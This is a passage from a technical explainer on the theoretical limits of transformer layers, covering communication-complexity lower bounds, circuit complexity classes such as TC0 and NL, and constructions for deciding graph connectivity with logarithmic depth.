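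Alice and Bob turn their calendars into a list of numbers that starts with 0, and they number the days from 2. For each day $i$, Alice writes $i$ if she is free and 1 if she is not. Bob writes $M - i$ if he is free and 1 if he is not. Since $0 + i + (M - i) = M$, the 0 belongs to a matching triple exactly when they share a free day. A list of 2,001 numbers encodes 1,000 days, so a layer that solves the triple task has to carry about 1,000 bits from Alice to Bob. *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention* (2026) extends the bound to groups of any fixed size $k \geq 3$, with a constant that shrinks exponentially in $k$.

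The result reflects a limit of attention scores, which compare only two tokens at a time. That is enough to identify a matching pair. In the triple task, however, any two numbers could belong to a triple if the right third number is in the list. The score therefore can't separate useful partners from useless ones, and the position would have to gather information from a large part of the input.

However, the lists in the proof are easy for two layers. Because the first number is 0, the first layer can test whether each of the other positions has a matching partner, and the second layer can combine the results at the first position. The theorem therefore separates one layer from two, but leaves open how many layers the triple task needs on arbitrary lists. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky conjecture that $mpHD$, the product of width, precision, heads and depth, must grow like a power of $N$. They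 reason that a position can draw on at most about $mpHD$ inputs after $D$ layers. If that number is well below $\sqrt{N}$, then probably no position will hold two members of a triple hidden at random. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (Saha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still described this as a conjecture in March 2026.

Triples are much easier to find when at least two of their numbers are close together. If two of the three numbers are always next to each other, two layers with three numbers per position are enough. If all three lie within $K$ positions of one another, a single layer of width about $K \log N$ is enough. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky suspect that language mostly has this kind of structure, since a subject, verb and object tend to appear close together.

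They also defined a form of attention that scores triples directly. In *third-order attention*, each position has two keys, $k$ and $k'$, and position $i$ scores pairs of positions:

$$s_{i,(j,l)} = \sum_{t} q_i[t]\; k_j[t]\; k'_l[t]$$

Softmax then runs over all $N^2$ pairs. A single head with five numbers per position solves the triple task, again using a cosine, now of the sum of three angles. This takes much more computation, since 1,000 tokens produce a billion scores per head instead of a million. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky present this form of attention as a theoretical device, though they think a factorized version that needs less computation might be practical.

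Some efficient designs instead make even the pair task hard for one layer. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies attention that compresses the text into blocks of $B$ tokens and reads only a few selected blocks in full. One such layer can find matching pairs only if $Hdp$ is at least proportional to $B \log n$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt.

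### Counting parameters instead of bits

In the communication proofs, the feed-forward network is free. Yu and colleagues charge for it by counting parameters. Their task is to find the smallest value of $2(1 + x_s \cdot x_t)$ over all pairs of positions in a sequence of $T$ vectors, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. They proved that one layer with $H$ heads of $n$ numbers each needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^{-k}$ parameters, where

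$$k = \frac{T - 2H}{H(n+1) + 1} - 1$$

Two layers, each with one head of six numbers, need only on the order of $\varepsilon^{-1}$. The first layer finds the partner that gives the smallest value for each position, and the second takes the minimum over positions. A single layer compares each token with the others only once, so the feed-forward network has to make the remaining comparisons.

For 1,000 vectors and four heads of 32 numbers each, $k$ is about 6.5. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes on the order of $10^{13}$ parameters with one layer and on the order of 100 with two. But the bound depends heavily on the number of heads. With the 32 heads of 128 numbers each in Muse Glimmer, $k$ is positive only for sequences longer than about 4,200 tokens, so the theorem gives no useful limit for shorter ones.

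### From one layer to many

The *pointer chasing* problem suggests how communication arguments might extend to deeper models. Alice and Bob each hold a table with $n$ entries, and they follow a chain of $k$ lookups that alternates between the tables. If they take turns for $k$ rounds, they need about $k \log n$ bits. With one round fewer, they need at least on the order of $n/k$ bits, as *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) notes. If each transformer layer amounted to one short message, this would prove that long chains need many layers.

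The second layer uses the vectors at all positions, so Alice and Bob have to compute the first layer's output at every position, which takes up to $2Hdp$ bits per position. Theorists usually assume that $Hdp$ is at least $\log n$, about the size of one token. The total is then enough for Alice to send Bob her whole half of the prompt, so counting bits no longer rules anything out.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, got around this problem for decoders, which are transformers with a causal mask. Theirs was the first lower bound for transformers with more than one layer that did not rely on an unproved conjecture. In their task, *L-sequential function composition*, the model starts from an item $i_0$ and applies $L$ functions $z_1, \ldots, z_L$, with a question $w = (w_1, \ldots, w_{L-1})$ that influences every step after the first:

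$$i_1 = z_1(i_0), \qquad i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell), \qquad \text{answer} = i_L$$

For example, $z_2$ could list each person's manager in every year, and $w_1$ could be the year in question. The prompt gives the functions in reverse order, from $z_L$ to $z_1$, then $i_0$, then $w$ as a single token. The tables differ enormously in length, with $z_L$ by far the longest.

The theorem applies to any $L$ up to roughly $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. An $L$-layer decoder cannot solve the task if

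$$Hdp \;\leq\; n^{2^{-4L}}$$

For any fixed $L$, the representation size has to grow like a power of the prompt length $n$. With $L+1$ layers, one head per layer is enough, and the width only has to grow like a power of $\log n$.

### The causal mask and the extra layer

Without the mask, a model could solve the task by pointer doubling. The first layer would copy $w$ to every position, so that each entry of $z_1$ would determine which year to look up in $z_2$, and likewise for the later functions. The model could then combine the tables' steps in parallel and finish in at most $2\log_2 L + 1$ layers. For 16 functions that is 9 layers, whereas a small decoder needs 17 when prompts are long enough.

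In a decoder, the entries of $z_1$ can attend to $z_2$, but $w$ comes after both, so they have no information about which year to use, and there are too many possible years to prepare an answer for each. Only the last position has access to $w$, and it has to follow the chain one lookup per layer, finding $i_0$ in the first layer, $i_1$ in the second, and $i_L$ in layer $L+1$. With one layer fewer, it would have to gather information from some table before determining which entry it needed. Alice faced the same problem with her table of mentors, and this is why a single layer makes such a large difference.

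The proof gives each part of the prompt to a separate player. In every layer, a player receives at most $2Hdp$ bits from each earlier player for every token in its own part. Players with short parts therefore receive little information, and the causal mask prevents the players with the long tables from receiving anything from later players.

Chen and colleagues then argue layer by layer. After $\ell$ layers, the tables $z_\ell, \ldots, z_L$ still have many possible versions that the later players cannot tell apart, because they would have received exactly the same messages under each one. The later players therefore send the same queries in the next layer whichever of these versions of $z_\ell$ is in the prompt, and the replies from the longer tables reveal only a little more.

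After $L$ layers, the last token has received the same messages for many different versions of the table $z_L$, so the model gives the same answer for all of them. If the model is correct, these versions must agree on every entry that the question could lead to. But there are too many such entries for this many versions to agree on all of them, which is a contradiction.

The exponent $2^{-4L}$ is so small that the theorem doesn't apply to any real prompt. Muse Glimmer's layers have a representation size of $65{,}536 = 2^{16}$ bits. For two layers the exponent is $1/256$, so the theorem applies only to prompts of at least $2^{4096}$ tokens. Even for one layer it requires $2^{256}$ tokens, but the direct argument about mentors already rules out a layer of this size at about 5,300 people. The true threshold is therefore probably much lower than the theorem's, at least for shallow models.

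### Extensions in 2026

Ye, He and colleagues applied the method to models that mix full attention with linear attention. In the communication model, the fixed-size state of a linear-attention layer adds only one short message between neighbouring players. They proved that if $Hdp \leq n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, a model with $L-1$ full-attention layers cannot compose $L$ functions, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear layers after each full one. So one full layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails to compose two functions on long enough prompts, while three full layers succeed. Similarly, 16 full layers with three linear ones after each can't compose 17 functions, but 18 full layers can. Ye, He and colleagues note that the task is theoretical and the practical consequences still need testing.

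Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, used the same task to compare transformers with quantum computers. Composing functions means looking up an entry in a table, using the result as the next address, and so on. A shallow quantum circuit can do such lookups if it has several copies of the input, but it cannot make these copies efficiently itself. They therefore changed the task so that the prompt already contains the copies and the circuit also has to check that they agree. A quantum circuit with depth of order $\log\log n$, followed by a single AND gate, solves the new task. The theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu implies that a decoder with a fixed number of layers needs $Hdp$ to grow like a power of $n$ to solve it.

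Arunachalam and colleagues describe the separation as entirely theoretical, and it assumes that the model writes no intermediate steps. Their analysis also helps explain why a decoder with too few layers fails. The mask and the limited representation size keep it from combining the question with the tables. The calculation itself is not hard, since ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can look up a table entry in constant depth, and so can compose any fixed number of functions in constant depth.

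### Why the argument does not reach connectivity

None of these theorems shows that connectivity needs more layers as graphs grow. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold half the edges of a graph with 1,000 vertices. Alice can discard every edge that completes a cycle among her own edges, since this doesn't change which vertices are connected. At most 999 edges remain, and she can send them to Bob in about 20,000 bits. Bob can then decide connectivity. In pointer chasing, the players must send far more bits if they have one round too few, but here a single short message is always enough. A two-party argument therefore can't prove that connectivity on this graph requires more than about 20,000 bits of communication, however many layers the model has. In a model with two or more layers, the first layer alone can deliver more than that, because every position receives its own message.

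The proof for decoders doesn't transfer directly either. Following a chain of functions is like following a path in a directed graph, but the question $w$ determines which path to take. In the original task, $w$ is a single token at the end of the prompt. In an edge list, the same choice would require a separate edge for every item the chain might reach, which would make the last part of the prompt long. The proof works only if that part is short, because a player with many tokens can receive entire tables.

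There is a more general obstacle to proving impossibility for transformers without the mask. Chen and colleagues showed that such a transformer can simulate circuits made of *symmetric gates*, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. A depth-3 circuit with $s$ wires and $n$ inputs becomes an 18-layer transformer with $Hdp$ on the order of $(s/n)^2$. A proof that 18 layers can solve connectivity only when $Hdp$ grows like a power of $n$ would therefore imply that depth-3 circuits for connectivity need substantially more than $n$ wires. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to prove such bounds, and for depth 3 they have no useful ones even when the number of wires is proportional to $n$. The simulation lets the weights differ between positions, which real transformers do not allow. But communication arguments never use the fact that positions share their weights,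 so a communication proof for connectivity would also have to prove the circuit bound.

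## What does circuit theory say about a fixed number of layers?

Theorists have argued that no fixed number of layers is enough for connectivity. Their argument treats the transformer as a Boolean circuit, and it holds only if an old conjecture about circuits is true.

A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Each gate takes bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. The *depth* of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and its *size* is the total number of gates. Gates at the same level work at the same time, so depth counts the steps that must run in sequence, as the number of layers does in a transformer.

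A circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so a problem with inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) points out that unrestricted families are unrealistically powerful. The circuit for length $N$ could have the answer to whether the $N$-th Turing machine halts built into it, even though no algorithm can compute this answer for every $N$. Theorists therefore usually require *uniform* families, in which one simple algorithm produces all the circuits.

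### Five classes of problems

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates | Does a two-hop path lead from A to B? |
| TC0 | the same circuits with majority gates added | Does the graph have more than half of all possible edges? |
| NC1 | circuits of logarithmic depth and polynomial size, with at most two inputs per gate | What is the value of a logical formula for given values of its variables? |
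| L | an algorithm with logarithmic memory | Does any path join A and B, ignoring arrows? |
| NL | an algorithm with logarithmic memory that may guess | Does any path along the arrows lead from A to B? |

The class L is unrelated to the symbol $L$ for the number of layers. A circuit has polynomial size if its number of gates is at most some fixed power of the input length. In AC0 and TC0, a gate can have any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

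To find a two-hop path in AC0, let $a_{uv}$ be 1 if there is an edge from $u$ to $v$. The circuit computes

$$\bigvee_{w} \left(a_{Aw} \wedge a_{wB}\right)$$

with one AND gate for each possible middle vertex $w$ and one OR gate to combine them. For paths of $k$ hops in a graph with $n$ vertices, the same method takes $n^{k-1}$ AND gates. That is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but a general test for connectivity has to handle paths of up to $n-1$ hops.

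Logarithmic memory can hold a few vertex numbers and counters, but not a list of visited vertices, so the usual search methods don't work. In a graph with a million vertices, each vertex number takes 20 bits. Omer Reingold nevertheless proved in 2005 that undirected connectivity is in L. An NL algorithm solves directed reachability by guessing the next vertex at every step and remembering only its current position and the number of steps so far. This works because some sequence of guesses reaches the target exactly when a path exists.

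The classes form a chain:

$$\mathsf{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathsf{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathsf{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathsf{L} \subseteq \mathsf{NL}$$

Circuits of logarithmic depth can count, so they can replace majority gates, which means that NC1 contains TC0. An algorithm with logarithmic memory can evaluate such a circuit one path at a time, so L contains NC1. NL contains L because an algorithm that is allowed to guess does not have to. Theorists have proved only that AC0 and TC0 differ, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. The other classes could all be equal. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 might contain every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

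### Building an attention layer from gates

Suppose a transformer reads $n$ tokens, its precision $p$ grows like $\log n$, and, for simplicity, its width is constant. Lookup tables can then do most of the computation in a layer. A circuit can implement a lookup table on $q$ bits with one AND gate for each input pattern whose answer is 1, NOT gates where the pattern has a 0, and an OR gate to combine the results. There are $2^q$ possible patterns, which is $n^c$ when $q = c \log_2 n$, so the circuit's size is polynomial in $n$. For example, with 1,000 tokens and 10-bit numbers, a table for a function of two numbers has about a million rows.

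The circuit can then compute a layer as follows:

1. **Scores.** The score $s_{ij}$ depends only on the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, which have a constant number of entries with about $\log n$ bits each. A lookup table gives the score for each pair of positions.
2. **Exponentials.** The circuit finds the largest score for position $i$ by comparing all pairs of scores, and subtracts it from the others. This doesn't change the attention weights, and it keeps every exponential between 0 and 1. Another table gives $e^{s_{ij}}$ and the products $e^{s_{ij}} v_j$, rounded to $p$ bits.
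3. **Sums.** The circuit adds up $n$ exponentials for the denominator and $n$ products for each entry of the numerator. These sums depend on far too many bits for a table, and this is where it needs majority gates.
4. **Division and the feed-forward network.** The sums have only about $\log n$ bits each, so one more table can divide them, add the old vector and apply the feed-forward network.

For the sums, the circuit first has to test whether at least $k$ of $r$ bits are 1. A majority gate can do this if it also receives $r-k+1$ constant ones and $k-1$ constant zeros. For example, with five bits and $k = 2$, the gate receives four extra ones and one extra zero, for a total of ten inputs. More than half of these inputs are 1 exactly when at least two of the original bits are 1.

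To add numbers instead of bits, the circuit repeats wires. If $a_{j,b}$ is the bit of the number $a_j$ that stands for $2^b$, then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{b} 2^b\, a_{j,b}$$

so the circuit feeds each bit $a_{j,b}$ into the majority gates $2^b$ times and counts the ones. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 then contribute three, two and one ones, for a total of six. The sum is exactly $k$ if there are at least $k$ ones but not at least $k+1$. To get each binary digit of the sum, an OR gate combines the results for all values of $k$ that have a 1 in that digit. Since $2^p$ is polynomial in $n$, so is the number of wires. (Negative numbers get a separate sum, which the circuit subtracts at the end.)

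One layer takes about twenty levels of gates in this construction. Using several heads adds no levels because they run in parallel, and neither does a causal mask, which only removes terms from the sums. A model with 52 layers therefore becomes a circuit with about a thousand levels, however long the prompt is. So a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC0.

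For wide models the tables would be too large. Two of Muse Glimmer's vectors together hold 212,992 bits, so a table for their score would need $2^{212{,}992}$ rows. The circuit instead multiplies two numbers at a time and adds the products with majority gates. If the precision grows like a power of $n$, even two numbers have too many bits for a table, but William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington proved in 2002 that TC0 circuits can still multiply and divide them.

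Unlike the communication proofs, this argument requires the feed-forward network to have a small circuit of constant depth. Its bound therefore need not hold for a wide model with unrestricted local computation.

### From hard attention to padded transformers

The first results of this kind were about simplified attention. In 2022, Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank showed that transformers are limited to AC0 if each head attends only to the single position with the highest score, because a circuit then only has to select that position and doesn't need to count. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the TC0 limit for softmax attention with logarithmic precision. David Chiang proved it for a stricter form of uniformity in a paper first posted in 2024.

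These theorems are upper bounds. They show that circuits can simulate transformers, but they don't prove the converse. On an input of length $n$, one attention layer compares about $n^2$ pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have $n^3$ or $n^{10}$ gates. *Padding* makes up for this difference by adding blank tokens to the prompt, up to any fixed power of its length. The model can then compute many gates in parallel at the blank positions. Their position encodings specify which other positions to read, and the layers evaluate the circuit level by level.

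To read the right position, a transformer needs an address that attention can match. Svete and colleagues use just two numbers for this. Position $t$ has the address

$$\left(\sqrt{1/t},\ \sqrt{1 - 1/t}\right)$$

which is a vector of length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the addresses are equal and less than 1 otherwise, so a sharp enough softmax selects the right position. But neighbouring addresses are very close together. The dot product for positions 1,000 and 1,001 is only about $10^{-10}$ below 1, and detecting that takes about 33 bits. The necessary number of bits grows in proportion to $\log t$.

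With this construction and matching upper bounds, Svete and colleagues determined exactly which problems padded transformers of fixed depth can solve:

| Precision | What padded transformers solve |
|---|---|
| constant | AC0 |
| logarithmic or polynomial | TC0 |

The result holds for any width up to a power of the input length $N$, as long as width times precision is at least proportional to $\log N$, so that a position can store its own number. It also holds for both softmax attention and *average hard attention*, in which a position attends equally to all positions with the highest score. Earlier work had matched padded softmax transformers to AC0 and TC0 only when their width grew logarithmically.

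Precision can therefore make up for width, but not the other way around. Each of a million positions can be labeled with 20 one-bit numbers or one 20-bit number. Both take 20 bits, but as inputs grow, the design with many small numbers is limited to AC0, while the design with one precise number reaches all of TC0. This is because low precision limits counting. If a model adds positive terms in four bits, the total can't go above 15, so the circuit only has to distinguish counts up to 15. AND and OR gates can do that by checking every group of up to 15 positions. This method doesn't work for majority, which depends on counts that grow with the input.

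It isn't clear which row of the table describes a real model. Muse Glimmer uses a constant 16 bits per number, but that is also about how many bits it takes to number the positions in a 128,000-token prompt. Svete and colleagues add that only the numbers computed during a pass need growing precision, so compressing the trained weights to a few bits does not by itself reduce what such a model can compute.

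The exact match also depends on padding, and it allows a different transformer for each input length, as long as an algorithm with logarithmic memory can construct them all. Svete and colleagues conjecture that ordinary transformers without padding cannot solve every problem in TC0. The upper bounds still apply to transformers without padding.

### Connectivity as the hardest problem in L

A problem is *complete* for L or NL if it belongs to that class and AC0 circuits can translate every other problem in the class into it. Undirected connectivity is complete for L. To see why, consider any algorithm with logarithmic memory. Its state at each moment consists of the contents of its memory and its position in the input and in the program. A state takes about $\log n$ bits to describe, so the number of possible states is polynomial. These states form the vertices of a graph, with an arrow from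 each state to the next. The algorithm answers yes exactly when the arrows lead from its starting state to a final "yes" state.

Ignoring the arrows does not change the answer. Suppose an undirected path joins the start to the "yes" state. No arrow leaves the "yes" state, so the last edge of the path must point towards it. The vertex before "yes" has only one outgoing arrow, which that edge already uses, so the previous edge must also point forward. The same argument applies to each earlier edge, so the whole path points towards "yes" and the algorithm reaches it. A test for undirected connectivity can therefore predict the answer of any algorithm in L.

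An algorithm that may guess can have several possible next states, so this argument fails for NL, and the arrows matter. Directed reachability is complete for NL. (Svete and colleagues call the NL-complete problem "graph connectivity".)

Suppose a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision could decide connectivity on graphs of every size. It would have an equivalent TC0 circuit, and putting the translation circuit in front would give a TC0 circuit for every problem in L. TC0, NC1 and L would then be the same class. If the transformer could decide directed reachability, NL would equal them too.

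Most complexity theorists don't believe that TC0 and L are equal. An algorithm in L can take a number of steps polynomial in the input length, with each step depending on the one before. If the two classes were equal, a constant number of parallel steps could replace every such computation.

The limit for undirected connectivity holds if TC0 differs from L, and the limit for directed reachability holds if TC0 differs from NL. The second assumption is weaker, since NL might be larger than TC0 even if L is not. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would establish both limits.

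Running the model many times and taking the most common answer doesn't get around the limit if TC0 does not contain L. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Let Me Think!* for a task where a vertex $s$ is connected to exactly one of two vertices $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the model has to decide which. A vote over polynomially many independent runs, each with a constant number of written reasoning steps, is still a TC0 circuit, because taking the vote only adds a majority gate. They proved that such a vote can't be reliably better than a coin toss as graphs grow.

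Any proof of the limit for padded transformers must also prove the assumption that TC0 and L differ. If the two were equal, then by the theorem of Svete and colleagues some padded transformer with a fixed number of layers would solve connectivity. A proof without this assumption might be easier for ordinary transformers, since they may be weaker, but it would still face the obstacle from depth-3 circuits described above.

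### Constant precision

At constant precision, we can prove without any conjecture that transformers of fixed depth cannot solve graph connectivity. These transformers can compute only functions in AC0, which does not include connectivity. The proof relies on a result from the 1980s that parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones, is outside AC0.

Any string of $n$ bits can be turned into a graph whose connectivity shows whether the number of ones is odd. The graph has two vertices, even$_i$ and odd$_i$, for each $i$ from 0 to $n$. If bit $i$ is 0, edges join even$_{i-1}$ to even$_i$ and odd$_{i-1}$ to odd$_i$. If bit $i$ is 1, edges join even$_{i-1}$ to odd$_i$ and odd$_{i-1}$ to even$_i$. The result is always two separate paths of $n$ edges, and even$_0$ is connected to odd$_n$ exactly when the number of ones is odd. For the string 101, which has two ones,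 the path from even$_0$ goes through odd$_1$ and odd$_2$ to even$_3$.

Each edge depends on a single bit, so AC0 circuits can build this graph. If they could also decide connectivity, they could compute parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do. Therefore, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and constant precision can decide connectivity on all graphs, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length and the prompt includes padding.

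The proof does not carry over to logarithmic precision, because TC0 circuits can count the ones and check whether the total is odd. The labels in this graph show where each vertex belongs in the order. If the problem is hard for TC0 at all, it is hard only on graphs whose labels do not show this order.

Even the unconditional result doesn't predict when a real model will fail. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that an AC0 circuit of depth $d$ needs roughly $2^{n^{1/(d-1)}}$ gates to compute parity on $n$ bits. That number is enormous for small $d$, but for a string of a million bits and the thousand levels that correspond to 52 layers, the formula gives about two gates.

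### How close a proof is

*TC0 wires*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, still listed the question of whether TC0 equals NC1 as open on 10 August 2026, and no separation had appeared by early December. Separating the classes requires showing that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomially many gates at every constant depth. Known lower bounds for threshold circuits, which are built from majority gates or weighted versions of them, are far weaker. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) raised the best known lower bound for circuits with two levels from about $n^2$ gates to about $n^{2.5}$, but only for a function from a class much larger than NL.

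For larger depths, the record in *TC0 wires* dates from 1997. Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that parity needs

$$n^{1 + c^{-d}} \text{ wires at depth } d, \quad \text{with } c \approx 2.41.$$

Ignoring constant factors, a million input bits then need about 2.7 million wires at depth 3 but only 1.002 million at depth 10.

A bound of almost this form would be enough to separate TC0 from NC1. Suppose the two were equal, so that formulas of size $n$ had constant-depth circuits with, say, $n^{10}$ wires. Then we could cut a balanced formula into pieces of size $n^{0.01}$, evaluate each piece with its own small circuit, and pass the results on to the next pieces. Each piece takes $n^{0.1}$ wires, and there are about $n^{0.99}$ pieces, for a total of about $n^{1.09}$ wires. The depth grows by a factor of about 100 but stays constant, and smaller pieces bring the exponent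 as close to 1 as desired. So a proof that evaluating formulas takes $n^{1.01}$ wires at every constant depth would show that TC0 and NC1 differ. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký published this argument in 2010. In 2019, Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that the 1997 bound would also be enough if it held for an NC1-complete problem and for every $c > 1$ instead of only 2.41.

The *natural proofs* barrier explains part of the difficulty. Many lower-bound proofs rely on an efficiently testable property that most functions have but functions with small circuits lack. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed functions that TC0 circuits can compute but no efficient test can distinguish from random ones, under standard cryptographic assumptions. If these assumptions hold, no property of this kind can separate TC0 from larger classes.

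### The complexity results of 2026

In 2026, AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory, but not whether TC0 differs from NC1, L or NL. OpenAI released results on 372 problems in October. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the parts related to theoretical computer science, has 40 groups of results in that field itself, and none of their titles mentions separating TC0 from any of these classes.

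The result closest to connectivity is L = RL = BPL. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes it as a full derandomization of logarithmic space. RL and BPL contain the problems that algorithms with logarithmic memory can solve if they can also make random choices. For example, a long enough random walk through an undirected graph will very probably find a path between two connected vertices. OpenAI proved that random choices add no problems to L, and *Complexity and Lean* (2026), on the same blog, reports that a Lean proof followed within days. Since connectivity is complete for L, a fixed-depth transformer that solved it would now put all of BPL into TC0. That makes such a transformer a little less plausible, but it doesn't prove that L is larger than TC0.

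In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that circuits made only of additions and multiplications need at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ gates, more than any polynomial, to compute the *permanent* of an $n \times n$ matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. Boolean circuits may be more powerful than algebraic ones, so the proof gives no bound for them. Even the Boolean version of the theorem would not help with connectivity, because it would show that certain counting problems have no polynomial-size circuits with depth of order $(\log n)^2$. Problems in TC0, L and NL all have such circuits, so the three classes could still be equal.

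The proof methods might matter more than the theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, which means constructing a problem that differs from everything a given class can compute. He says this should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. Fortnow, however, writes that the proofs provide no technique for separating the traditional classes.

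None of the depth limits for connectivity or reachability rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about running time that was refuted in October. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true, takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm needs only about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$.

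Some bounds on the running time of attention do rely on the strong form of the hypothesis, which the same algorithm refutes. In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song used the strong hypothesis to show that when the entries of the queries and keys are large enough, no algorithm can compute attention over $n$ tokens in far fewer than $n^2$ steps, even approximately. Such proofs use problems like *orthogonal vectors*, the problem of deciding whether any two vectors in a list have a dot product of zero. The strong hypothesis implies that this takes about $n^2$ steps for a list of $n$ vectors. The bounds have lost that support, but they may still be true, since, as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. They also concern how fast a computer can run a layer, not what a stack of layers can compute.

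A proof that P ≠ NP would not necessarily decide what a fixed number of layers can compute on a graph, because TC0, L and NL all lie inside P and could be equal even if P and NP are not. P versus NP is still open. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon, but Aaronson wrote in a post of 25 November 2026 that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far".

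## How many layers do connectivity and other global graph problems need?

If TC0 differs from L, no fixed number of layers can decide connectivity on graphs of every size, so the number of layers must grow with the graph. Two constructions from 2024 and 2025 show that logarithmic depth is enough, which means adding a few layers each time the graph doubles in size. That is practical for large graphs, unlike one layer per vertex. If a conjecture about parallel computing is true, transformers of moderate width can't solve the problem if depth grows more slowly than logarithmically.

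### Repeated squaring

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, constructed a transformer that decides directed reachability. Their construction extends pointer doubling to graphs with branches. The model stores, for every pair of vertices, whether a path leads from one to the other, instead of storing one pointer per vertex.

For a graph with $n$ vertices, the prompt starts with the $n^2$ entries of the adjacency matrix, one token each. Next come $n^3$ blank padding tokens, one for each triple of vertices. The prompt ends with $s$ copies of one symbol and $t$ copies of another, which give the numbers of the starting vertex and the target. The total length is

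$$N = n^2 + n^3 + s + t$$

Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ hops leads from $i$ to $j$. The token for the pair $(i,j)$ stores this value. The token for the triple $(i,k,j)$ stores $C_\ell(i,k,j)$, which is true if paths of at most $2^{\ell-1}$ hops lead from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$. With $A(i,j)$ for an arrow from $i$ to $j$, the rules are

$$B_0(i,j) \iff A(i,j) \ \text{or}\ i = j$$
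$$C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \iff B_\ell(i,k) \ \text{and}\ B_\ell(k,j)$$
$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff C_{\ell+1}(i,k,j) \ \text{for some } k$$

The last two rules amount to multiplying the table of reachable pairs by itself, hence the name "repeated squaring". In the five-vertex graph with arrows A→B, B→C, B→D, C→D and E→D, $B_0(A,B)$ and $B_0(B,D)$ are true, so $C_1(A,B,D)$ is true, and so is $B_1(A,D)$. No triple $(A,k,E)$ ever becomes true, because no arrow points to E.

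The rules don't miss any path, because every path of at most $2^{\ell+1}$ hops has a midpoint that divides it into two parts of at most $2^\ell$ hops each. If a path exists, some path has at most $n-1$ hops, so $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds of squaring are enough.

Each round takes two layers. In the first layer, the token for $(i,k,j)$ uses two heads to look up the values for $(i,k)$ and $(k,j)$, and the feed-forward network checks whether both are true. In the second layer, the token for $(i,j)$ attends equally to the $n$ triples $(i,k,j)$ and receives the average of their values. This average is 0 if none of the triples is true and at least $1/n$ otherwise, so the feed-forward network can distinguish the two cases by comparing the average with $1/(2n)$.

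The averaging step lets one layer combine $n$ values at once, while a circuit whose gates have two inputs needs $\log_2 n$ levels to do the same. Merrill and Sabharwal note that such circuits can't decide directed reachability in logarithmic depth unless NC1 equals NL.

Before the squaring starts, the model needs 17 layers of preparation. Most of them work out which pair or triple each position stands for, by dividing the position's number by $n$. Counting from zero, token 13 of a five-vertex graph belongs to row 2 and column 3, because $13 = 2 \cdot 5 + 3$. One final layer looks up the answer for $s$ and $t$, so the total depth is

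$$L = 18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

Every round uses the same two layers, whose weights don't depend on the size of the graph. The width is constant, and the precision grows like $\log n$. Unlike ordinary language models, the construction uses average hard attention and applies a causal mask to only some of its heads.

### Graph sizes for real depths

Solving the formula for $n$ gives the largest graph that the construction handles with a given number of layers:

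| Layers | Largest graph | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 128 vertices | 2.1 million |
| 52 | 131,072 vertices | about $2 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 80 | 2.1 billion vertices | about $10^{28}$ |

Merrill and Sabharwal also give a simpler bound, $n \leq 2^{(L-20)/2}$, which allows for rounding and yields half these sizes. They describe the limit for 80 layers as practically unbounded, which is true of depth, but no computer could process the prompt for a graph that large. With 128,000 tokens, the construction can handle only 50 vertices, which takes 30 layers. Prompt length would therefore limit a model like Muse Glimmer, which has 52 layers, long before depth did.

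The sizes in the table are guarantees, not limits, so another design might do better with the same depth.

### Massively parallel computation

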